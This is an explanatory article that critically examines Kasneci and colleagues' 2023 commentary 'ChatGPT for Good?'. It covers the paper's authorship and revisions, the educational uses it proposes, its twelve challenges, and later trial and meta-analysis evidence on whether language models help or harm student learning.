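# Kasneci et al., "ChatGPT for good?" (2023): claims, authorship and reception

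## How the paper came about and who wrote it

In early 2023, a group of 23 researchers from three German universities published *ChatGPT for Good?* (Kasneci, Seßler and colleagues, 2023), a nine-page article on what programs like ChatGPT could do for education. They argued that such programs could help learners and teachers at every level, from primary school to professional training, and that the risks were manageable. The article is a commentary, which argues for a view by citing selected studies, without new data or a systematic search of the literature. It appeared in *Learning and Individual Differences*, an educational psychology journal, a few weeks after the researchers had posted a preprint (a version made public before journal publication).

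OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free service on 30 November 2022, and by 4 December it had more than a million users. The launch caused "considerable dismay" at schools and universities, according to *ChatGPT can lead to greater equity in education* (2023), the Technical University of Munich (TUM) press release about the paper. By January, New York City had banned the program from its schools' devices and networks.

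ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text or respond to it. The models discussed here use a design called the transformer. When a transformer produces a word, a mechanism called self-attention weighs how relevant each part of the input is, which lets the model connect words that are far apart. Developers first pre-train the model on a huge general collection of text. They can then fine-tune it by training it further on a small specialised collection, such as chemistry answers that teachers have already marked.

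Most of the language-model studies that the paper cites used GPT-3, BERT or something similar. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and writes new text in reply to a prompt, often for tasks it wasn't specifically trained to do. BERT, which Google released in 2018, learned by filling in missing words and predicting whether one sentence follows another. Researchers mostly use it to sort and label existing text, for instance to judge the feedback that students give each other. Only one study in the paper's review of earlier research tested ChatGPT itself. Kung and colleagues gave it questions from the United States medical licensing exam, and it scored at or near the pass mark. There was little else to cite two months after ChatGPT's launch, so the paper contains less about ChatGPT than its title suggests.

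### From preprint to journal

Kasneci and colleagues posted the preprint on EdArXiv, a server for education research, on 30 January 2023, two months to the day after ChatGPT's release. They worked quickly, as several web pages in the reference list have an access date of 22 January, eight days before the posting. TUM issued its press release on 7 February. The same day, Bernius (2023), in *ChatGPT for Good?*, introduced the text as "our position paper" on the website of a TUM software engineering group.

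The journal also published the paper quickly. LMU's *New article on ChatGPT and the influence of large language models* (2023), a notice from Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität München (LMU), announced the published version on 10 March, 39 days after the preprint. The paper is article 102274 in volume 103 (April 2023). Unless the authors had submitted an earlier draft, the access dates of 22 January mean that submission, peer review, revision and typesetting took less than seven weeks. The exact submission and acceptance dates would narrow that limit. The speed is less surprising for a commentary than for an experiment, since the referees had no data or statistics to check.

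The journal version was free to read only until 28 April 2023, while the preprint stayed open, so both texts have had readers. They differ little, and the twelve challenges, the remedies under each and the closing remarks are almost word for word the same. The most visible change is from "position paper" to "commentary" in the abstract and conclusion. The journal version also lacks the preprint's heading with the phrase "Review of Research". This was a fair correction, because the authors don't explain in either version how they searched for studies or why they chose these ones.

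The largest cut was to the survey of language models. The preprint has six paragraphs on who built GPT, BERT, XLNet, T5, RoBERTa, GPT-3 and BLOOM and how each works, while the journal version has one. The cut also removed two doubtful statements. One called GPT-3 "the largest available language model", although the title of the BLOOM paper in the preprint's reference list gives that model 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3. The other described GPT-3's text as "almost indistinguishable from human-written text". The authors also dropped the study they had cited for that claim.

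The journal version has a short section, headed "Unknown unknowns", that was not in the preprint. It is the most cautious passage in the article. In it, Kasneci and colleagues concede that much is unknown about how to use these models well in teaching, and they call for research on fitting models to specific needs, on bias and on copyright. They add that language models "can only serve as assistive tools" and "cannot replace the teacher".

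By contrast, another sentence added near the start of the journal version says that every learner has different preferences, abilities and needs, and that language models therefore offer "a unique opportunity" for personalised learning, with material, pace or feedback fitted to the individual. This worsened an existing tension with the last of the twelve challenges, which the authors left unchanged and which says that current models are "not able to adapt to the diverse needs of students and teachers".

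The reference list barely changed in the revision. Both versions cite 67 works. The revision dropped a study on telling human from machine text and added a 2021 paper co-written by Enkelejda Kasneci about an experiment with virtual-reality classrooms. It added no new evidence on whether language models help people learn.

### The authors

Thirteen authors listed TUM as their university, nine listed LMU, and Gjergji Kasneci, who is named last, listed the University of Tübingen. The table sorts them by field, though some could fit in more than one. Jürgen Pfeffer, for instance, works on computational social science and could also be grouped with the social scientists.

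| Field | TUM | LMU | Tübingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science, data science and mathematics | Enkelejda Kasneci, Kathrin Sessler, Daryna Dementieva, Georg Groh, Stephan Günnemann, Stephan Krusche, Jürgen Pfeffer | Eyke Hüllermeier, Gitta Kutyniok, Albrecht Schmidt | Gjergji Kasneci |
| Education and psychology | Maria Bannert, Oleksandra Poquet, Tina Seidel | Frank Fischer, Michael Sailer, Matthias Stadler | |
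| Teaching of a school subject | Tilman Michaeli (computing), Claudia Nerdel (life sciences) | Stefan Küchemann, Jochen Kuhn (both physics) | |
| Law and policy | Urs Gasser | | |
| Physics | | Jochen Weller | |

Eleven of the 23 authors come from computing, and ten study education or the teaching of a subject. That is a better balance than one might expect of a paper about new software. One author is a lawyer, and none is listed as a practising school teacher.

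The paper cites three studies of automatic feedback on students' work, two of which involved its co-authors. Sailer and Fischer ran an experiment with trainee teachers, and Krusche worked with Bernius on a system that cut grading effort by up to 85%. Academics often cite themselves, and there is nothing improper in it, but these results are among the most concrete in the paper, and the people reporting them had built or tested the systems.

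The journal version ends with a contribution statement, which the preprint lacks. The statement uses CRediT, a standard list of contributor roles. It lists Enkelejda Kasneci and Gjergji Kasneci under conceptualization, methodology and writing the original draft, and the other 21 authors only under review and editing. Nobody is listed for collecting or analysing data, as one would expect of a commentary.

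It is fair to call the paper's position the joint view of 23 people, because researchers who sign a paper normally stand behind all of it and the conclusion refers to "the optimism of the authors" without exempting anyone. It would be a mistake to count it as 23 separate expert judgements. "Review and editing" can mean rewriting a section or fixing a comma, and the contribution statement does not link anyone to a particular passage. Gasser's name on the paper does not mean that a lawyer drafted the advice on copyright, and Bannert's does not mean that a specialist in learning drafted the pages on over-reliance, the danger that the model does thinking the learner or teacher needs to do. The two people who wrote the first draft are both computer scientists.

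In 2025, *On opportunities and challenges of large multimodal foundation models in education*, by Küchemann, Avila and colleagues, extended the argument to models that also handle speech, images and video. Ten of its 20 authors had signed the 2023 commentary, including both Kasnecis, Fischer, Sailer and Kuhn. The new paper kept the same order of opportunities, challenges and mitigation strategies. Its authors were still hopeful that the newer models could "revolutionize personalized learning", and they still listed over-reliance and bias among the concerns. This is some evidence that these ten, at least, held the 2023 position and had not just signed a colleague's draft. The absence of the other 13 proves little, since people skip follow-up papers for many reasons.

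Enkelejda Kasneci coordinated the 2023 paper. She holds the chair of Human-Centered Technologies for Learning at TUM and directs its Center for Educational Technologies, which she was still setting up when the preprint came out. She earned her doctorate in computer science at Tübingen in 2013 and was professor of human-computer interaction there before she moved to Munich in August 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared. According to her TUM profile, *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*, her research is on how people interact with machines, with an emphasis on virtual and augmented reality and on eye tracking. The key publications it lists from before 2023 cover topics such as estimating from video whether pupils are paying attention, and none is about language models.

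But by February 2023 her group had already built a tool that used language models to comment on pupils' essays, so she was developing the kind of software whose benefits the paper describes. Gjergji Kasneci had worked on language models more directly. In 2022 he, Sessler and others published a method for using them to generate artificial data tables. He led a data science group at Tübingen as an honorary professor and was chief technology officer of Schufa, a German credit bureau, until 2023. He has since moved to a chair for Responsible Data Science at TUM.

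### How the paper is built

The journal version has six parts:

1. **Introduction.** A short account of language models, followed at once by the opportunities for learners and for teachers.
2. **Current research.** Studies from the learner's side and the teacher's side, then the section on "Unknown unknowns".
3. **Innovative educational technologies.** Language models as a component of virtual and augmented reality.
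4. **Key challenges and risks.** Twelve problems, each with what the authors call a mitigation strategy, usually a bulleted list of measures.
5. **Further issues.** Interfaces that suit different ages, languages other than English, and unequal access.
6. **Concluding remarks.**

"ChatGPT for good?" unusually sets out the benefits in its introduction, before discussing any of the studies on language models in education, so the research in part 2 reads as illustration of a case already made. Part 3 is easier to understand as a reflection of Enkelejda Kasneci's own field than as a step in the argument.

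In the concluding remarks, the authors attach conditions to their optimism. Schools and universities must meet "stringent" requirements on privacy and security, among other things, and people must keep monitoring and guiding the use of the models. The authors write "We believe" before stating that "despite many difficulties and challenges, the discussed risks are manageable". That wording is accurate, because they offer their mitigation strategies as "a starting point" and report no test of whether any of them works in a classroom.

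## What the paper says language models can do for learners and teachers

Kasneci and colleagues propose uses for six groups of learners and then for six parts of a teacher's work.

| Learners | Proposed uses |
|---|---|
| Elementary pupils | Correct grammar, ask questions that make pupils think about a text, summarise and explain hard passages |
| Middle and high school students | Write practice problems and quizzes, give step-by-step solutions, help with the writing style of each subject |
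| University students | Summarise and outline texts, point to resources and unexplored research questions |
| Group and remote learners | Structure a debate and comment on it live, suggest edits to joint writing, set exercises at each student's level |
| Learners with disabilities | Work with text-to-speech or speech-to-text software, translate, highlight what matters in a text |
| Professional trainees | Help with reports, legal documents or medical records, after fine-tuning on texts from the field |

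| Teacher's work | Proposed uses |
|---|---|
| Personalised learning | Analyse a student's writing, give tailored feedback, suggest suitable material |
| Lesson planning | Turn a set of documents into a syllabus, write questions for different ability levels |
| Language teaching | Explain grammar and vocabulary, translate, offer conversation practice |
| Research and writing | Correct typos, improve style, summarise difficult texts |
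| Professional development | Summarise new teaching methods, make teaching materials clearer |
| Assessment | Highlight strengths and weaknesses in essays so that grading is partly automatic, check for plagiarism |

Only the proposal for learners with disabilities includes a condition about staff, which is that speech therapists, educators or other specialists should adapt the technology to the learner. A later part of the paper, mostly a forecast, adds virtual and augmented reality, where a language model could generate what a virtual teacher or classmate says.

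In nearly all its proposals, "ChatGPT for good?" says that the model can produce something, such as a summary, and that this can help students understand, remember or think. The second claim is the one that needs evidence, but the paper cites only one source in the pages that present the twelve uses, a magazine article about ChatGPT's blunders. For example, a step-by-step solution might teach a high school student how to do the next problem, or it might just spare the student from working through this one. To tell which, researchers have to separate task performance (how well a student does while the AI is available) from the learning outcome (what the student knows or can do afterwards without it).

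### What the cited studies measured

Most of the cited researchers who worked with GPT-3 or a similar model evaluated the quality of its output. Dijkstra and colleagues generated multiple-choice questions for reading comprehension. Bhat and colleagues generated questions for a data science course, then had human experts and a second GPT-3 model judge them. MacNeil and colleagues had GPT-3 explain pieces of code. ChatGPT's result on the US medical licensing exam also shows what the model can answer, but not whether medical students who revise with it do better.

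The summaries of these studies tend to be generous. Kasneci and colleagues write that Sarsa and colleagues showed that Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, could produce exercises "together with the correct solution". But according to *Practical and Ethical Challenges of Large Language Models in Education* (Yan, Sha and colleagues, 2023), Codex produced a sensible exercise with a suitable solution about three times in four in that study, and 67% of its code explanations were accurate. A teacher who checks everything could work with that, but a beginner studying alone might not notice the mistakes. Kasneci and colleagues also seem to misdescribe a chemistry study by Moore and colleagues as an evaluation of students' answers, whereas its title refers to questions that students had written.

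The cited study closest to tutoring is also the least encouraging. Tack and Piech (2022) examined how GPT-3 and Blender, another conversational model, replied to students in teaching dialogues. Both gave adequate replies, and Blender especially seemed to understand the learner, but both were much worse than humans at helping the student. This is a concern for tutoring because a student may trust a program that seems to understand. Kasneci and colleagues conclude only that more research is needed, and they don't apply the result to their proposal for remote tutoring.

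A smaller set of studies looked at effects on people. Abdelghani and colleagues used GPT-3 to write cues that prompt children to ask more and deeper questions, and reported promising results. Zhu and colleagues found that automated feedback helped high school students revise scientific arguments about climate. For language learning, "ChatGPT for good?" relies on a review of conversational AI and on studies of chatbots, including one of Google Assistant, a voice assistant rather different from GPT-3.

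Sailer and colleagues (2023) ran the most relevant experiment. Trainee teachers practised diagnosing pupils' learning difficulties in a simulation. Some received feedback that neural networks adapted to what each trainee had written, and others received static feedback. The group with adaptive feedback justified their diagnoses better. Kasneci and colleagues do not mention whether the diagnoses were correct. The experiment supports the idea that tailored comments can improve reasoning, at least among adults using a system designed for that exercise, which is a very different situation from a twelve-year-old using ChatGPT.

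Bernius, Krusche and Bruegge (2022) measured the effort of grading. Their system generated feedback on written answers in large courses with high precision, and it cut grading effort by up to 85%. Students thought the feedback had improved, but their opinion of it is weak evidence of learning. Like the Sailer experiment, this study shares authors with "ChatGPT for good?"

As the paper describes them, none of the GPT-3 or ChatGPT studies tested what students could do later without the model. The authors partly acknowledge this gap, citing a review that found few empirical studies of how to teach well with chatbots. For teachers, they rely instead on surveys from Europe, Nigeria and South Korea about attitudes to AI in general. Those surveys help predict whether teachers will accept the tools, but not whether pupils will benefit.

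A systematic search would have made the gap easier to notice. In March 2023, Yan and colleagues posted a scoping review, which uses fixed search rules to map a field. They searched four main databases for work from 2017 to 2022 and found 854 records. After removing duplicates, two researchers independently screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, leaving 118 peer-reviewed papers. These covered 53 educational tasks, from grading short answers to predicting which students would drop out.

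This method has the advantage of giving totals against which to compare each count. Of the 118 papers, 109 used BERT or a variant and only three used GPT-3, while GPT-3 features in about half a dozen of the studies that Kasneci and colleagues picked. Some of the difference arises because Yan and colleagues excluded preprints and short papers. Yan and colleagues also placed each system on a nine-step scale of technological readiness. Eighty-nine were at step two, applied research. Seven had reached step five, trials in real learning environments, and none had got further. Yan and colleagues concluded that the systems had yet to show improvements in everyday teaching and learning. Their review stops just after ChatGPT's release and does not grade the quality of the studies, but its findings make it hard to infer benefits from working prototypes alone.

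### Whether students learn more

According to Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, researchers had published 39 meta-analyses of AI in education by October 2026, and all of them reported substantial benefits. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into an average effect. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled 62 studies of ChatGPT and found an effect of g = 0.70, meaning the ChatGPT groups scored 0.70 standard deviations above the control groups. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student with ChatGPT did better than about 76% of the students without it. Wang and Fan (2025) pooled 51 studies and found an effect of 0.87 for learning performance.

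Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Color Me Confounded* that these numbers would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which exist only to support learning. They checked whether the two groups in the underlying studies had received comparable teaching, practice and time. Often the groups had not, or the researchers had reported too little to tell. In some studies, students could still use ChatGPT during the final test, so the score measured task performance rather than learning.

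The two meta-analyses do not confirm each other either, because Deng's set included 31 of Wang and Fan's 51 articles. Lawson and colleagues had to discard four of the remaining 20: a duplicate, a retracted article, one with no control comparison and one that was itself a meta-analysis. The journal retracted Wang and Fan's article in April 2026.

Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, had already argued that an interpretable experiment needs a precise account of what the ChatGPT group did, an equally clear account of what the control group did, and a test that measures learning. Only a small minority of the Deng studies they audited met all three conditions. Weidlich is also an author of the Lawson paper, so the two verdicts are not fully independent.

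Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor outside that group, reached a similar conclusion. He audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses and found impossible statistics and references to papers that do not exist. Barshay reports that in one underlying study, nursing students who spent three hours a week with an instructor using AI outscored students who had no study sessions.

Publication bias also makes the evidence less reliable, because studies that find a benefit are more likely to be published. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, an analysis of 1,840 effect sizes from 67 meta-analyses, found strong evidence of severe publication bias and extreme variation between studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, a reply to Wang and Fan, states its result in the title.

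Language models may still help students learn. The researchers who studied 67 meta-analyses still think a positive effect is plausible, in a passage that the National Education Policy Center (NEPC) quotes, and Weidlich and colleagues acknowledge that the averages could be too low as well as too high. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) maintain a running meta-analysis of generative AI in mathematics learning. In its first version, they found a small positive effect (g = 0.31) across 15 studies, which is less than half of Deng's figure but covers only mathematics.

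Averages of this kind are of limited use when one study uses ChatGPT to fix grammar and another uses it as a tutor. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University took a better approach in their November 2026 update of *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, selecting studies for quality and then sorting them by use. Of the 1,686 papers in their repository, only 52 met their standard for strong causal evidence, and most of those were randomised trials. The repository also includes descriptive work and reviews, so the other papers were not all experiments that fell short of the standard, but 52 is still a small number for a technology already in so many classrooms.

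Having AI explain new material seems to help students learn more often than having it do their work for them, although neither use helps consistently. This distinction applies across the uses that Kasneci and colleagues list. In one trial, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 US undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, using either generative AI or traditional resources. The AI group knew more both immediately afterwards and a week later. Students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay wrote better essays while they had it, but had no advantage when they later wrote without it. This comparison was exploratory because students chose how to use the tool and may have differed in other ways.

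So there is some support for the proposal to explain hard texts to students, while the value of summarising, outlining and editing for them depends on whether the student still does the thinking. The experiments on over-reliance support the same conclusion. What counts as good help is less clear. In March 2026, a review by the same Stanford group (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) reported that tools with teaching guardrails, such as chatbots that guide students through the reasoning but withhold the answer, showed more promise than general chatbots. By November the group had to qualify this. Cao and colleagues gave 199 US college students feedback from GPT-5, and those who got the answer and an explanation at once scored higher afterwards than those who first got encouragement and hints. This gives some support to the step-by-step solutions in the 2023 paper, at least for adults.

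Kasneci and colleagues claim benefits for learners from primary school upwards, but most of the newer trials took place in colleges and universities. Langreo (2026), in *Harvard Taps 5,000 Studies to Show How AI Helps or Hinders Learning*, reported that AI's effects can differ with a child's age and the skill in question. Results from undergraduates are therefore weak evidence of how AI would affect a seven-year-old who is learning to read.

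### Feedback, grading and lesson plans

The paper's proposals for teachers have held up better, especially the one on feedback. In a trial that Walker and colleagues describe, teaching assistants at a US university who received AI suggestions wrote nearly twice as much feedback, of higher quality, in the same time. Their students produced better revisions but did not do significantly better on a later test. In German secondary schools, Meyer and colleagues found no significant difference between AI and teacher feedback in students' revisions or in what they wrote next. These results fit Kasneci and colleagues' expectation that software could take over part of the work of commenting, but give less support to their hope that the comments would make students learn more.

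Errors in grading matter more than errors in feedback, because a student can ignore a poor comment but not a wrong grade. The older systems that Yan and colleagues reviewed often agreed well with human raters on essays, with a weighted kappa of about 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They did worse at classifying short answers to questions that were not in their training data, where the best F1 score, a measure of accuracy that also runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61. These results are from models that predate 2023, so they are weak evidence of what current ones can do. They still show why a single accuracy figure for "grading" would be misleading, and why the paper's word "semi-automate" was sensible.

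A trial in England found that teachers with AI spent less time preparing lessons, with no detectable loss in the quality of their plans. In Türkiye, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave secondary teachers a broad AI support tool, which the teachers mostly used to generate materials that they accepted with little revision. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Test scores did not change significantly overall, but they fell among students whose teachers had been performing below the median. The Turkish trial does not establish that the unrevised materials were the cause, but it does show that saving teachers time does not necessarily benefit their students. Kasneci and colleagues often treat the two as the same.

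### Personalisation and the twelfth challenge

"ChatGPT for good?" promises personalised learning throughout, but in the last of its twelve challenges (4.12) it denies that current models can adapt to diverse needs.

The most charitable reading is that the promise concerns future systems, or systems that a teacher guides. Kasneci and colleagues call the problem a limitation of "the current technology" and expect more advanced models to adapt better. Their remedies add data on a student's prior knowledge and performance, the teacher's own curriculum, and a teacher who helps to shape the material, all of which a bare chatbot lacks. In the pages on teaching, the teacher uses the model to create personalised lessons, and a teacher who knows the pupils can find it useful for this even if it has no information about them.

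This reading resolves the contradiction in only part of the paper. In the pages on learners, the authors write that a model used for remote tutoring can set exercises and assessments to fit each student's level, so that students can learn at their own pace. They present this in the present tense, as something models can do, without mentioning a teacher or student data. They could have removed the contradiction with a sentence saying which promised uses needed extra software or a teacher and which ChatGPT could already support.

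Later trials give the charitable version some support. Chung and colleagues (2026) followed 770 Taiwanese high school students through a five-month Python course in which everyone had the same GPT-4o tutor. For some students, software chose each exercise based on how they had been working, while the rest went from easy to hard in a fixed order. The first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a certification test taken without AI. Since both groups had the tutor, the gain came from the adaptive sequence, which is close to the first remedy under 4.12. The effect is modest, but few studies in this literature measure actual learning over months.

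The teacher-guided version seems to take more work. *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?* (Aniefuna, 2026) describes a study by Candace Walkington and colleagues in which seven middle school mathematics teachers used ChatGPT to fit problems to the interests of their 521 students. One of its suggestions for a lesson on circles was Minecraft, a game built out of square blocks. Even sensible suggestions could fail to interest students who wanted a problem about a particular game or character rather than video games in general. The teachers supplied that knowledge themselves and spent extra time adapting the output.

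Kasneci and colleagues say that tailored materials will save teachers time, but they also rely on teachers to make the tailoring work, which takes time. The mathematics teachers spent that time, while the teachers in Türkiye mostly accepted what the tool gave them. When asked whether the extra work is generally worth it, Walkington declined to give a blanket answer.

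## The twelve challenges and the proposed remedies

Kasneci and colleagues discuss twelve challenges in part 4 of their paper, the last of which is lack of adaptability. The table groups the challenges by subject, using the paper's numbering, and gives some of the remedies for each.

| Group | Challenge | Risk | Some of the proposed remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on people | Over-reliance by learners (4.3) | Effortless answers weaken critical thinking and problem-solving | Teach the model's limits, use it to explore ideas, check its answers elsewhere |
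| | Over-reliance by teachers (4.4) | The model displaces the teacher's own instruction | Training, creative student projects, monitoring of classroom use |
| | Lack of expertise (4.5) | Schools don't know how to fit the models into teaching | Research, guidance based on cases, open materials, teacher networks |
| Trust in the output | Bias (4.2) | The model repeats or amplifies unfairness towards some groups | Diverse training data, tests on different groups, human review |
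| | Cost of verification (4.10) | Someone has to check facts and keep the model current | Several authoritative sources, fact-checking standards, updates |
| | Telling knowledge from plausible text (4.11) | Students believe false statements that read well | Lessons in evaluating and corroborating information |
| Integrity and law | Copyright (4.1) | Output may reproduce passages from the training texts | Authors' permission, clear terms of use |
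| | Detecting machine-written work (4.6) | Teachers can't tell who wrote an answer | Research on detection, teaching that calls for creative use of models |
| | Privacy and security (4.8) | Student data may leak or serve other purposes | Consent, encryption, audits, a plan for breaches |
| Resources and fit | Cost (4.7) | Schools can't afford to maintain a model | Open pre-trained models, partnerships, shared computing |
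| | Sustainability (4.9) | Models use a lot of energy | Efficient hardware, renewable energy, governance rules |
| | Lack of adaptability (4.12) | Models don't fit the needs of different students and teachers | Data on students, the teacher's curriculum, human guidance |

Eleven of the twelve challenges have a short statement of the risk followed by a list of measures. Challenge 4.11 has a sentence of advice instead of a list. The lists contain 57 measures, mostly noun phrases such as "Regular audits of the data privacy and security measures", so they seldom specify who should act. Of the four measures on copyright, a school could perhaps carry out only one, telling users about the rules. Asking authors for permission to train on their work is a job for the model's developer.

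The lists also don't rank the measures and give hardly any way to tell whether one has worked. Under 4.4, Kasneci and colleagues recommend monitoring classroom use to make sure it doesn't harm learning, but they don't suggest a test or a threshold. Some measures work against each other. Personalising the output under 4.12 requires data on each student's knowledge and performance, which adds to the privacy risk under 4.8. Checking answers against several sources takes time that the models are supposed to save.

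The lists were still useful as "a starting point", because few schools had thought about the challenges or remedies when the paper appeared. Whether the risks are manageable depends on how well the proposed remedies work.

### Over-reliance

Kasneci and colleagues list over-reliance by learners as a challenge because the model makes answers so easy to get that it can "amplify laziness", and students lose interest in investigating and reaching their own conclusions.

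The five remedies don't quite fit this explanation. Three of them (learning about the model's limits, checking its answers against books and having teachers review them) mainly protect students from wrong answers. But copying a correct solution skips as much work as copying a wrong one. The other two, using the model to explore ideas and adding problem-solving activities to the curriculum, address the problem more directly. None of the five would change the software, for instance to give hints instead of answers.

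*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary chatbot with software of that kind. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then took a closed-book exam on similar problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes, some had a chatbot resembling ChatGPT, and some had an AI tutor. Both programs ran on GPT-4, but the tutor's hidden prompt also included the solution, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints without revealing the answer.

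In practice sessions, the classes without AI averaged 28 points out of 100. The chatbot classes scored 14 points higher and the tutor classes 36 points higher. On the exam, the classes without AI averaged 32, the chatbot classes scored about 5 points lower, and the tutor classes did about as well as those without AI. The widely quoted 17% loss is the chatbot classes' shortfall as a share of that low average of 32. It equals about 0.2 standard deviations, which is still a lot for a tool that had just raised the same students' practice scores by half.

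An earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives more detail on the cause. The chatbot solved the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the harm. Where it made more logical errors, students who used it did worse in practice but showed no significant extra loss on the matching exam problems. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they had used the chatbot as a crutch. If so, better fact-checking would have done little to help them. Students with the chatbot also did not think they had learned less.

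The tutor had the solution and did not reveal it. Because it differed from the chatbot in both respects, the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed. The tutor removed the harm, but its students did no better on the exam than those who had practised from books.

Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, who co-wrote "ChatGPT for good?", ran an experiment in April and May 2023, soon after that paper appeared (*Cognitive ease at a cost*, 2024). They gave 91 students at a German university 20 minutes to find out whether sunscreen containing nanoparticles is safe, and randomly assigned 47 to Google and 44 to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Afterwards, the students wrote a recommendation to a fictional friend without using notes. Those with ChatGPT reported less mental effort on all three scales, but mentioned an average of 1.2 of the seven points listed as relevant, compared with 1.9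 in the Google group.

That is a count of points rather than a full measure of reasoning, so the subtitle's claim that language models "compromise depth" is rather strong. The study is also dated, because ChatGPT could not search the web then and search engines now include language models, as Stadler and colleagues noted. The general finding has held up, however. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) covers seven experiments with 10,462 participants, and its results support the view that people develop shallower knowledge from a model's summary than from web search, even when the core facts are the same. Some of that evidence is self-reported.

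The loss may last for weeks. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they studied, and those who had used a chatbot freely scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

Two large studies from 2026 look at ordinary schoolwork, where nobody assigned students an AI tool. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county for up to 30 months. After six months of AI use, homework scores had risen by 18%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The loss on the entrance exams for high school and college was similar but took about two years to develop, so short experiments could miss it.

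These effects are very large for education, at about 1.4 standard deviations of a pupil's average monthly exam score, or roughly half that within a single subject. One reason for caution is that pupils reported when they had started using AI, although teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. The method also depends on the assumption that users' and non-users' scores would otherwise have moved in parallel. If some pupils turned to AI because they were losing interest in school, as they might have, the estimate would include some decline that AI did not cause.

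Sina Rismanchian and researchers at the publisher McGraw Hill made a cleaner comparison in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). They analysed millions of interactions on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, and compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, which are harder to enter. By late 2025, high school students were spending 31% less time on word problems than before ChatGPT, but about the same time on graphing problems, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. On supervised college placement tests, the share of word problems answered correctly fell from about 80% to about 60%, while graphing results did not decline. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone used AI, but a general decline in mathematics should have affected both kinds of problem.

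By contrast, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to AI helped US undergraduates who studied a technical topic. Their trial, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, showed a gain of 0.28 standard deviations immediately and 0.21 a week later. They also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19.

Time probably explains part of the disagreement. The undergraduates worked in a supervised room for up to 35 minutes, and both groups used almost all of it. Those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. A pupil at home can stop as soon as the answer appears. In the Chinese county, the average time per assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes, and most of the exam losses were among AI users who finished unusually fast. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users had similar exam scores. AI might therefore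 help students learn more per minute but less overall, because they work for less time. The pupils chose how long to work, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

Evidence is mixed on whether software that withholds answers helps students, as it should if the problem is lost effort. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that used hints, written advice or compulsory note-taking to steer students towards working with the AI instead of delegating to it. Test scores rose in four. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review from a company that sells AI tools, also warns that general chatbots without guardrails can harm critical thinking.

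One of the two exceptions comes from a team that included Stephan Krusche, a co-author of the 2023 paper. According to the Technical University of Munich's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* (2026), 275 students did a programming task with an AI tutor that gave only hints, with ChatGPT, or with ordinary web resources. Both AI groups did better on the task than the group without AI, but neither understood the concepts better. Only the hint tutor increased students' intrinsic motivation. The university's summary warns that unrestricted use hides "less learning", which is a stronger claim than the finding of no significant difference.

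Two more of the 2023 authors, Kuhn and Küchemann, were involved in an earlier study, *Challenges and Opportunities of Moderating Usage of Large Language Models in Education* (Krupp, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), in which 40 people were given hard physics questions. Participants with plain ChatGPT pasted in the question or did something equally unreflective in 47% of their queries, compared with 23% for those with a bot that gave hints. The hint group still had the lowest average score. With groups of 8 to 12 people, the differences in scores weren't significant, and the 47% comes from only 15 queries.

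Students who doubt their own ability may be at particular risk. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (October 2026), a study of students learning to write proofs, found that less confident students used the AI more, and that students who sent the chatbot more messages scored lower on the next exam. The messages may not have caused the lower scores, since struggling students may ask for more help. Better models may not solve the problem. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between versions of ChatGPT, though meta-analyses in this field have serious faults.

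The main evidence of over-reliance by teachers is the Turkish trial of an AI support tool, which involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Alp Sungu, who led the trial, told FutureEd that teachers may be using AI "as a replacement with very minimal interaction". The first remedy in section 4.4 is to use the models only as a supplement, which restates the goal without giving a way to reach it.

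### Detecting machine-written work

Kasneci and colleagues mention two technical ways to recognise machine-written text. One is GPTZero, a detector that had just come out, which uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. If a model gives each successive word a probability of about one in ten, the perplexity is about ten. Text from a language model tends to have low perplexity because it is generated mostly from likely words. But plain or formulaic human writing is also predictable, and a student can edit machine text to make it less predictable. The paper's explanation, that perplexity "hints at generalization capabilities" of the writer, is confusing.

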